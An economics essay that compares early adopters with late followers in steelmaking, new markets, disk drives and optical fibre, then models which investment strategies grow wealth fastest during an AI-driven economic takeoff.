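### Oxygen furnaces in America and Japan

Japan had overtaken America in steel production by 1980, partly because of the basic oxygen furnace, which American steelmakers were slow to adopt. As discussed earlier, their delay may have been sensible. The furnace blows pure oxygen into molten iron and makes a batch of steel in under an hour, while the older open-hearth furnace took most of a working day.

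An Austrian company began using the basic oxygen furnace commercially in 1952. McLouth, a small producer near Detroit, adopted it in 1954, and the first Japanese company did so in 1957, but the two largest American companies waited until about 1964. By 1965 the furnace made about 55% of Japan's steel and 17% of America's.

During the 1950s the American steel industry added tens of millions of tons of open-hearth capacity, although a better furnace, the oxygen furnace, was already in use. The economists Walter Adams and Joel Dirlam argued in 1966 that the big American companies had blundered. Alan McAdams and other defenders replied that the early oxygen furnaces were small and unproven at the scale of American mills. Oxygen furnaces also used less scrap metal, which was cheap in America and expensive in Japan.

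Faster growth in Japan's steel output can explain much of the gap between the two countries, even if American steelmakers made no blunder. Japan's output rose from about 13 million tonnes in 1957 to 41 million in 1965, while America's rose only from 102 million to 119 million. If both countries had used oxygen furnaces for all of this growth and replaced no existing furnaces, oxygen furnaces would have made 69% of Japan's steel in 1965 and 14% of America's. The actual American share was slightly higher than 14%.

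This defence covers the furnaces that American companies already owned, but not the open hearths they were still building in the late 1950s, because they had not yet spent that money and could have chosen either kind of furnace. Some of the added capacity came from cheap enlargements of existing furnaces, which may have been sensible. Building the rest looks like a mistake from about 1958, when the new furnace had been working in Austria for six years.

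Leapfrogging theory fits this case only loosely. Japanese wages were lower, as the theory requires. But the new furnace was cheap to build and run, so American experience with the old furnace was not a good reason to reject it. Japan's main advantage was that it needed many new furnaces.

### Firms that open new markets

Researchers long believed that the first firm in a market tends to keep a large share of it. Most of the evidence came from a database called PIMS, which included only businesses that had survived and relied on managers' descriptions of their own businesses. Managers described 52% of the businesses as pioneers. These pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half of them led their markets.

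Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked for pioneers that had disappeared. They searched hundreds of articles and books for the first firm to sell each product, preferring sources written when the product was new. Early sources matter because people forget firms that fail. In the 1960s, journalists described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the biggest chain of highway restaurants in the world.

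In 36 product categories with identifiable pioneers, 47% of the pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under their original brand. The table compares pioneers with early leaders, the firms that had the largest market share when the product's sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

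The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years. Golder and Tellis suggest that a firm may do better to let others explore a market first and then enter with large resources.

Golder and Tellis's table cannot support that advice on its own. Early leaders are firms that had already succeeded, so their 8% failure rate leaves out every follower that entered late and never succeeded. The study restored the failed pioneers to the record but not the failed followers.

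"Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?" covers about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category. If every brand had the same chance, a pioneer would lead its market 10% of the time and have an average of 10% of the sales. Pioneers actually led 11% of the time and had 10% of the sales, so by this rough comparison, being first made little difference. If the sample left out some obscure followers, pioneers did slightly better than average.

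The results also depend on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis count 3M as the pioneer in copying machines because it was selling them nine years before Xerox. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter, consider Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis object that any leader could be called a pioneer if its category were defined narrowly enough. Counting Xerox as the pioneer would raise the share of pioneers that still led their markets from 11% to only 14%.

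Later evidence is more favorable to pioneers in industrial goods. Among 167 such markets in an American buying guide, 66% of the first entrants survived for ten years, compared with 48% of the early followers. Part of this difference comes from the years when the pioneer had no competitors. If survival is measured from the arrival of the first rival, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 7, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The sample also leaves out markets that died within ten years, so it misses pioneers whose products nobody wanted.

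Pioneers do worse where technology moves quickly. In Golder and Tellis's data, 67% of pioneers selling durable goods failed, compared with 28% of those selling nondurable goods. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examined 36 categories for vintage effects, the advantage a later entrant gets from newer technology. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where these effects were large. They also did worse where customers cared mainly about quality, and better where customers wanted variety.

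Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, found that innovative latecomers could grow faster than the pioneer and win more repeat purchases. But latecomers that did not innovate had fewer potential customers than the pioneer and got less from their marketing.

### Why disk-drive makers switched late

The history of hard disk drives helps explain why established firms fall behind. The industry moved through five disk sizes, from 14 inches to 2.5 inches. Only about half of the firms making one size moved to the next, and those that did moved about two years later than newcomers. The others disappeared as customers stopped buying their old drives.

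Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed directly. The data came from a trade publication that followed the world's manufacturers every year.

An established firm faced the two opposing pressures described earlier. Its new drive would take sales from its old one (cannibalisation), but the firm also wanted to forestall rivals. Its costs could be higher or lower than a newcomer's.

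In Igami's model, an established firm decides each year whether to leave the industry, keep selling only old drives, or pay a one-off cost to add new ones. A potential newcomer decides whether to pay to enter. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers would switch between the two drive sizes, and calculated each firm's profit for any number of competitors. He then found the costs of adding new drives that best explained the firms' decisions.

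He measured each force by simulating the industry without it. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, established firms lagged behind newcomers in adopting the new drive.

| Simulation | Gap |
|---|---|
| All forces present | 10.3 |
| Established firms ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore their effect on rivals | 16.5 |
| Both groups pay the same to switch or enter | 51.7 |

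Cannibalisation explains about half of established firms' delay in switching, or at least 57% in the published version (Igami 2017). The wish to forestall rivals made these firms switch sooner, and without it the gap between them and newcomers would have been 59% larger. High costs do not explain the delay, because established firms paid less than half as much to switch as newcomers paid to enter.

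The cost estimates need careful interpretation because a newcomer's cost includes setting up a business, most of which it could recover by selling the business later. After subtracting that resale value, newcomers paid less than a third of what established firms did, so they may have been better at the innovation itself. Igami also could not calculate useful margins of error for these costs.

Firms that switched late often survived. At the peak, seven established firms and ten newcomers were making the new drives. By 1998, four of the established firms and three of the newcomers remained. Seagate, an established firm that was slow to adopt the 3.5-inch drive, is one of the three manufacturers left after the mergers described in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016).

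### Cheap fibre after the crash

Later buyers can also win by acquiring existing assets for much less than they cost to build, as happened with optical fibre. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre in the late 1990s than internet traffic needed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. At the end of 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. In 2004 an Indian company, VSNL, agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the American company Tyco more than $2 billion.

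The cables still worked as well as on the day they were laid. Better equipment at their ends had multiplied the traffic each fibre could carry by sending many colours of light through it at once. For the cable owners, this was disembodied progress, but demand did not grow fast enough to use the extra capacity, so the improvement made the glut worse.

The later buyers of fibre got the same cables as the first owners at a small fraction of the cost, because they had money when the first owners had run out. Fibre was a good thing to buy in a glut because it lasts for decades and new equipment can keep improving it. A buyer who waits for a glut of AI chips would get a similar discount but far fewer useful years.

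### When a lead survives

A leader's existing skills helped it stay ahead in some of these industries but were little help in others. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung stayed first through successive generations of memory chips. It earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had few competitors, and reinvested them in the next. Its technical skills also carried over, much as methods and data do for an AI developer. Digital Equipment Corporation had been just as successful in minicomputers, but that success did not save it when customers moved to personal computers.

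A leader also needs the money to switch technologies and a reason to spend it. Global Crossing had too much debt to survive a fall in prices, although its network worked. Established disk-drive makers could afford the new drives more easily than newcomers could, but expected to gain less from them. Some pioneers may be right to give up their markets if they can earn more elsewhere.

Resale can make it easier for early investors to switch to newer technology. A steelmaker that could have sold its open-hearth furnaces for a good price would have had more reason to replace them, because keeping them would have meant giving up that money. But old equipment sells for a good price only if someone else still wants it and the rest of the industry isn't selling at the same time.

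A pioneer can lose its lead and still earn more overall than a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study by William Boulding and Markus Christen which found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. If a pioneer earned $1 a year more than a follower for 13 years and $1 a year less forever after, its profits would still have the higher present value at any interest rate above about 5.5%. It could do better still by leaving the market after the first 13 years.

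## Which strategy grows fastest during an AI takeoff

A pioneer that gives up its market can still end up rich, and who comes to own the economy depends more on owners' wealth than on their rank in any one industry. Selection here means that the strategy whose wealth grows fastest holds a rising share of all wealth, which can happen without anyone going bankrupt. If two groups start equally rich and their wealth grows at 10% and 5% a year, the first owns 62% of their combined wealth after ten years and 92% after fifty.

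### Three strategies

Suppose three owners start with equal wealth. The early investor owns machines and spends all the rental income on more machines. The waiter holds short-term bonds and reinvests the interest. The consumer also owns machines but spends all the rental income on consumption.

If an owner reinvests a share *s* of the gross rental, the owner's wealth grows each year at

*s*(*R*/*P*) − *d* − *q*,

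where *R*/*P* is the rental as a share of the machine's price, *d* is wear and *q* is the rate at which equivalent new capacity gets cheaper. The waiter's wealth grows at the interest rate, *r*. For somebody who reinvests everything, buying therefore beats waiting when *R*/*P* is above *r* + *d* + *q*, the user cost. When the two are equal, timing makes no difference.

This is simple arithmetic on the user cost rather than a published result. The next table uses the earlier example of 5% interest, 5% wear and a *q* of 40%, where the break-even rental is 50% of the price. The rates are continuous, so growth of 45% multiplies wealth by 1.57 in a year.

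| Strategy | Rental 90% of price | Rental 50% | Rental 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investor, reinvests everything | +45% | +5% | −5% |
| Early investor, consumes a fifth of the rental | +27% | −5% | −13% |
| Waiter | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| Consumer | −45% | −45% | −45% |

If full reinvestors and waiters start with equal wealth, after five years the reinvestors own 88% of the combined total at the highest rental, while the waiters own 62% at the lowest rental. The consumer falls behind both in every column.

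Counting machines is a misleading way to judge who is ahead. At the break-even rental, the early investor's capacity grows by 45% a year, but its value grows by only 5% because the price of machines falls by 40%. The waiter's bonds also grow by 5% a year, so the capacity they could buy grows by 45% too. A company that doubles its computing power every 18 months may therefore be increasing its wealth no faster than someone with a savings account.

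*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses almost the same formula for machines that can build more machines. The stock of machines grows at *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output that owners save, *A* is the number of machines each machine can build in a year, and *d* is the share of machines lost to wear each year. If each machine builds half a machine a year, owners save 80% of the output and wear is 5%, the stock grows by 35% a year. If *A* also rises, growth keeps speeding up.

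Their formula has no *q*, so a unit of output always makes one unit of capital. A rise in *A* raises the productivity of old and new machines equally. All progress is therefore disembodied, and early investors miss none of it. This hardly matters for their main conclusion, that self-reproducing machines would raise economic growth dramatically. But the model can't show which owners would gain if new machines made old ones obsolete.

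Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) responds to a claim that AI will shrink labour's share of income to nothing as capital accumulates. It concludes that obsolescence, which the claim leaves out, makes unlimited accumulation harder. In its example, AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a return of at least 3% after that loss. Capital must then earn more than 33% a year, however much of it already exists, or accumulation eventually stops.

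However, the 33% is a share of the machine's price, which obsolescence lowers. If 5 points of the loss are wear and 25 are obsolescence, a $1,000 machine must earn $330 a year now, but a year later the same capacity costs $779 and needs to earn only $257. Accumulation stops only if extra machines lose their usefulness faster than this requirement falls. The essay's hurdle is therefore a good guide to whether one purchase pays, but it poorly predicts how many machines the world will end up with.

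### Spending gross income

Obsolescence also increases the growth that owners lose by consuming part of their rental. At the break-even rental, an owner who reinvests everything grows at 5% whatever *q* is. Without obsolescence, the break-even rental is 10% of the price, so consuming a fifth of the gross rental lowers growth by 2 points. With a *q* of 40%, the break-even rental is 50% of the price, and consuming a fifth of it lowers growth by 10 points.

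After ten years, the owner in the first case has 82% as much wealth as somebody who reinvested everything. In the second case, the figure is 37%.

The difference arises because most of the larger rental repays the owner's original investment. Net income, which is the rental minus wear and the fall in price, is 5% of wealth in both cases. An owner who consumed a fifth of net income would lose one percentage point of growth with or without obsolescence. Obsolescence weakens selection for early commitment because it raises the rental at which buying beats waiting. It strengthens selection for reinvesting gross income, but an owner who calculates net income correctly faces no extra penalty for consuming part of it.

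A firm's accounts can hide the problem if they depreciate machines too slowly. Suppose a firm earns the 50% rental but depreciates its machines over six years. In the first year it sets aside a sixth of the price, or 17%, and reports the other 33% as profit, although its true profit is 5%. If it pays the reported profit to shareholders and reinvests the rest, its wealth shrinks at a rate of 28% a year.

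A company that doubles its spending on chips every two years is unlikely to pay out too much, but a leasing fund that distributes its income might.

### Sudden breakthroughs

When progress is steady, wealth grows fastest if it is all in machines or all in bonds, depending on how much the machines rent for. A mixture of the two does better if sudden losses can occur.

Suppose capital earns 20 points a year more than bonds in ordinary times. At random, once in five years on average, a breakthrough destroys 60% of its value. An owner keeps a constant fraction *f* of wealth in capital and the rest in bonds. Over a long period, the owner's wealth grows at a yearly rate of

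*r* + 0.20*f* + 0.20 ln(1 − 0.6*f*).

The middle term is the extra return on capital, and the last term is the average yearly effect of breakthroughs on the logarithm of wealth. The sum is highest when *f* is two thirds. The results below assume 5% interest.

| Share of wealth in capital | Loss in a breakthrough | Growth of average wealth | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
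| One third | 20% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Two thirds | 40% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| All | 60% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| One and a half times, with borrowing | 90% | 17.0% | −11.1% |

The third column shows an average over all possible futures, and a few with hardly any breakthroughs dominate it. The last column shows the growth an owner will almost certainly experience if the process goes on long enough.

The example applies a rule for gamblers. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives tips on baseball games over an unreliable wire. If the tips are right 60% of the time and the bets pay even money, betting everything makes the gambler's average wealth grow by 20% a bet, but leaves him only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten bets. Staking 20% of his capital each time maximizes his long-run growth, at about 2% a bet.

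Kelly's rule applies only to people who can reinvest their winnings and choose the size of their stakes. A gambler who is allowed to bet one dollar a week, and can't reinvest his winnings, should pick the bet with the highest average return. A subsidiary that receives a fixed budget and sends all its profits to its parent company is in much the same position.

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who stick to a fixed rule. *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (Breiman, 1961) removed that restriction. It showed that no strategy does better than Kelly's in the long run, however it varies its bets, and that one that stays different enough falls behind without limit. Kelly's rule also minimizes, or nearly minimizes, the expected time to reach a large enough wealth target.

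The strategy that grows fastest in the long run can be behind for decades. In the machine example, there is a 37% chance of no breakthrough in the first five years, in which case an owner with everything in capital ends those years 40% richer than one with two thirds in capital. The owner with everything in capital still has a 43% chance of being ahead after 20 years and a 33% chance after 50. A takeoff could end well before Kelly's rule had much effect.

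Until a breakthrough comes, the owners who take the most risk grow fastest. The borrower in the table grows at 35% a year in ordinary times, compared with 18% for the owner with two thirds in capital. Just before a breakthrough, most of the richest firms would be borrowers, and an observer might conclude that borrowing was the best strategy.

Keeping some bonds pays off after the breakthrough. For every $100 they had before it, the owner with two thirds in capital now has about $27 in old machines and $33 in bonds, and can immediately spend $13 of the bonds on the new technology to bring capital back to two thirds of their wealth. The owner with everything in capital has $40 in old machines and can't buy the new technology until they earn more.

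The result also depends on capital earning well above its average losses. A one-in-five yearly chance of losing 60% lowers the average return by 12 points a year. If capital earned only 12 points more than bonds in ordinary times, buying and waiting would do equally well on average, as in the earlier example of a machine whose rental includes a reward for risk. But the best fraction to invest would be zero, and in the long run an owner who held only machines would fall 6 points a year behind someone who waited.

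But somebody has to own the machines, so rental rates would rise until enough people wanted to own them. Owners who cared only about long-run growth would hold two thirds of their wealth in capital if it earned an extra 20 percentage points, and all of it if it earned an extra 30.

### Selection among investors and among firms

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what everybody else buys. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys this case, including Blume and Easley's 1992 result that a trader whose rule gives the fastest expected growth in wealth share, whatever happens, eventually owns everything. One such rule is to save at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and divide the savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

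A trader can be rational, in the economist's sense of having consistent preferences, and still build wealth more slowly than an irrational trader, because people may rationally prefer a smoother life or more consumption today to the fastest growth.

Saving can also make up for poor judgement. In the simplest model in the survey, suppose the true chance of a breakthrough is 20% a year. One investor knows this and consumes 6% of her wealth each year. Another puts the chance at 10% but consumes only 1%. By Blume and Easley's formula, the mistake lowers the second investor's wealth growth by 4.4 points a year, while the extra consumption lowers the first's by 5.2 points. The second investor therefore ends up with all the wealth. If the first consumed only 5%, she would end up with it instead.

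Those results assume that total income stays within fixed limits, which an AI takeoff would break. When growth is unlimited, people's willingness to accept uneven consumption over time also matters. For example, two investors might be equally patient and have equally good judgement but value consumption differently. One values it by its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same satisfaction, while the other gets less from each further doubling (a relative risk aversion of 2). The formula puts the second investor 2 points behind if the economy grows at 2% a year, and 30 points behind if it grows at 30%.

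An investor who expects to be much richer later sees little reason to save now. At the growth rates of an AI takeoff, differences in saving would affect investors' wealth more than almost any mistake about breakthroughs. Selection would favour people who keep saving even though they expect to be enormously rich.

The basic result also requires that investors can insure against every outcome, but nobody sells general insurance against a breakthrough that makes a data centre obsolete. Without complete insurance, optimists may push asset prices so high that well-informed investors choose to save less, and the well-informed investors' share of wealth can then shrink towards zero.

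Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found that when firms grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, survival depends on the owner's patience multiplied by the firm's return on an extra dollar. Suppose one owner values a dollar of consumption next year at 95 cents today and earns 5% on investment. A second owner who values it at 90 cents must earn about 10.8% to keep up. If the second owner earns less, their firm's share of the industry shrinks towards zero.

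Capital markets change this result. If investors all know which firms are well run, they fund only those, so badly run firms never operate and there is no selection among firms. If investors disagree, selection acts on the investors, and a badly run firm lasts as long as its backers have money. AI companies rely heavily on outside funding, so the share of income a firm reinvests may be a poor predictor of how fast it can grow. It is a better predictor of who will own the firm, because when a firm pays out its income and expands with outside money, most of the gains from growth go to the outside investors.

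### Scarcity, glut and slower progress

Neither buying nor waiting is likely to grow fastest throughout a takeoff, because rentals and prices would change. The next table divides an imaginary takeoff into three phases, using a plausible sequence and invented numbers. Interest and wear are 5% throughout.

| Phase | Length | *q* | Break-even rental | Actual rental | Early investor | Waiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
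| Scarce capacity | 2 years | 40% | 50% | 90% | +45% | +5% |
| Rapid supply growth | 2 years | 60% | 70% | 50% | −15% | +5% |
| Slow progress | 4 years | 5% | 15% | 20% | +10% | +5% |

An investor who holds machines throughout the eight years turns $100 into $272, while one who always waits ends with $149. The early gains more than offset the losses during the glut. An owner who sold all their machines at the end of the first phase and bought again at the start of the third would have $406.

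The worst time to buy is the start of the second phase, after waiting two years while others got rich. Someone who buys then finishes with $122, less than if they had never bought. Waiting two more years would have left them with $182.

Selling at the right moment is harder than it looks in the table. If everybody expected the glut, used prices would fall before it arrived, so the owner could not sell at the old price. Rental prices can stay below the user cost only because too many machines already exist and they take years to wear out.

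How long a glut lasts depends mostly on how fast demand grows. Suppose the industry has 50% more capacity than customers want at a rental that covers the user cost. If demand grows at 50% a year, growth and wear absorb the excess in about nine months, compared with 2.7 years if demand grows at 10%. A glut in the middle of a takeoff could therefore be short, unless the takeoff stalls.

Jensen Huang's figures for autumn 2026 imply that new AI capacity rented for 70% of its price after running costs. That looks like the first phase, although rents were already falling and manufacturers expected to ship many more chips in 2027.

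Waiting stops paying when progress slows. If chips approach physical limits and *q* falls from 40% to 5%, the break-even rental drops from 50% of the price to 15%. Investors then have little reason to hold bonds, because later machines will be only slightly better. An unexpected slowdown is a windfall for early owners. A machine that buyers had priced for rapid obsolescence still earns 50% of its price but now loses only 10% of its value a year, so its owner's wealth grows at 40% a year until competitors add enough capacity to bring the rental down.

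Other limits could make machines a poor investment. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources. If machines cannot easily replace it, it eventually holds back growth, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Someone who had bought land or energy supplies would then have done better than someone who bought chips early or waited to buy them.

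They doubt that such a hard limit is close. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. In a milder case they consider, 5% of income always goes to the fixed resource. Full automation would then let the economy grow at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with one and a half times when a third of income goes to capital. Even then, growth would eventually stop if technology stopped improving.

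### Whether waiters could still buy in

An investor who waits needs somewhere safe to keep money. Long-term bonds would be a poor choice because a takeoff could push up interest rates, which would lower bond prices. If rates rose by ten percentage points, a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose 63% of its value, slightly more than the owner of machines lost from the breakthrough.

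Short-term loans avoid this problem, but lending to chip owners is still risky. If an owner buys $200 of chips with $100 of their own money and $100 of borrowed money, a 60% loss leaves the chips worth $80, which is not enough to repay the lenders in full.

That leaves mainly short-term government debt, which is in limited supply. If safe assets made up a tenth of all wealth, investors would have to hold nine tenths of their wealth in capital on average. With the breakthroughs described above, investors who wanted the fastest long-run growth would hold that much only if capital earned 26 points more than safe assets. Investors who waited would keep their money but earn a much lower return than owners of capital usually received.

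Money in the bank is also of little use if the things that matter can no longer be bought. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour at an unknown date. Households then get control of the AI workers according to how much capital they own on that date. If allocation is proportional, a household with 10% more capital than its neighbour gets 10% more AI labour, but it might get 46% more if allocation favours the rich more strongly.

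Households therefore race to save. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% in the main scenarios, compared with about 3% without the race. Machines earn less than these rates because people accept lower rental income in return for a claim on future AI labour. Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, since everybody consumes less and nobody gets ahead.

In this model, a household that waits earns a high interest rate until AI arrives. But the formula for allocating AI labour counts only capital, so a household that held only bonds at that point would receive no AI labour. The ordinary user cost of capital leaves out the benefit of receiving AI labour by owning capital.

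Maresca assumes this rule without explaining what would bring it about. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour. If people could build more AI workers after the breakthrough and sell them at cost, someone who had waited could buy some then. Higher saving might also pay for data centres and bring AI sooner, making the race less wasteful. Maresca leaves investment that can increase the supply of AI labour to later research.

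A more ordinary way to exclude waiters would be to control the supply of chips. In the break-even example, an owner's capacity and a waiter's purchasing power both grow by 45% a year. If the early owners also made the chips, they could keep the improvements for themselves and sell outsiders the same performance at the same price every year. The outsiders' purchasing power would then grow by only 5% a year, from interest, while the early owners' capacity would grow 40 percentage points faster.

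Chipmakers would lose sales by keeping their chips, so this makes sense only if they expect to earn more by using the chips than by selling them. In 2026 most people with enough money could still rent or buy advanced chips, and those who waited could expect to get them later. American export rules had already taken that option away from many Chinese companies. A leader with better access to hardware could also keep its advantage in the way Sytsma's simulations describe.

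Someone who waits and cannot buy chips might still buy shares in the companies that own them. This works only if those companies sell shares to outsiders at a price that does not already reflect all the profits buyers expect.

### Booms whose capital outlasts the investors' gains

In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2025), investors who overpay for AI can leave the economy permanently richer while doing badly themselves. AI capital in his model does work that people used to do. As it accumulates, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer. Their saving lowers the interest rate, which makes it worthwhile to keep a larger stock of capital.

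The economy can therefore settle into a state with little AI capital and a high interest rate, or one with a lot of AI capital and a low interest rate. If it starts in the first state and investors price everything correctly, it stays there, because investing more would be profitable only if the economy already had a lot of capital.

Optimism can carry the economy into an AI takeoff. When investors overestimate the return on AI capital, they bid up its price, and firms respond by building more. The optimism fades because actual returns never confirm it. For example, investors who start by overestimating the return by 6 percentage points a year might overestimate it by 3 points after two years and 2 points after four.

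Once AI is in use, each addition to the capital stock reduces the optimism needed to keep investment going, and beyond a certain level the economy needs none. If the stock reaches that level before investors learn the truth, prices fall back but the capital remains. If investors learn the truth earlier, prices crash and the capital stock gradually shrinks to its old level.

In this model, workers' share of income falls, but their wages never drop below where they started because firms add ordinary equipment along with AI. Wages end up higher if the transition succeeds. These results depend heavily on the assumption that firms keep adding ordinary equipment as fast as AI labour.

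The investors do worse because they cut their consumption to pay for the boom and buy at prices that later fall. The interest rate during the boom equals the actual return on capital plus the extra return that investors imagine. A small investor who did not share the optimism could therefore earn more than the owners of capital by lending at that rate. In the example where the optimism fades, this lender would be 14% ahead after four years, even without a crash. Nobody does this in Caballero's model, because all investors have the same beliefs.

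The model is theoretical, and its figures are illustrative. The second state exists only if the economy can put a great deal of AI capital to use and people save a larger share as they get richer. Without that saving behaviour, the economy generally has only one state it can settle into.

There is a little evidence on interest rates. Caballero cites Andrews and Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI model releases. He considers this consistent with a low interest rate after the transition. The finding does not test Maresca's prediction, which concerns one-year rates.

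The fibre-optic boom ruined many of its first investors but left working cables. This fits his account of investors better than his account of permanently lower interest rates. After an AI boom, the chips would go out of date sooner than the cables did. The buildings and power connections would probably stay useful longer than the chips, and whoever bought them after a crash could install the latest chips.
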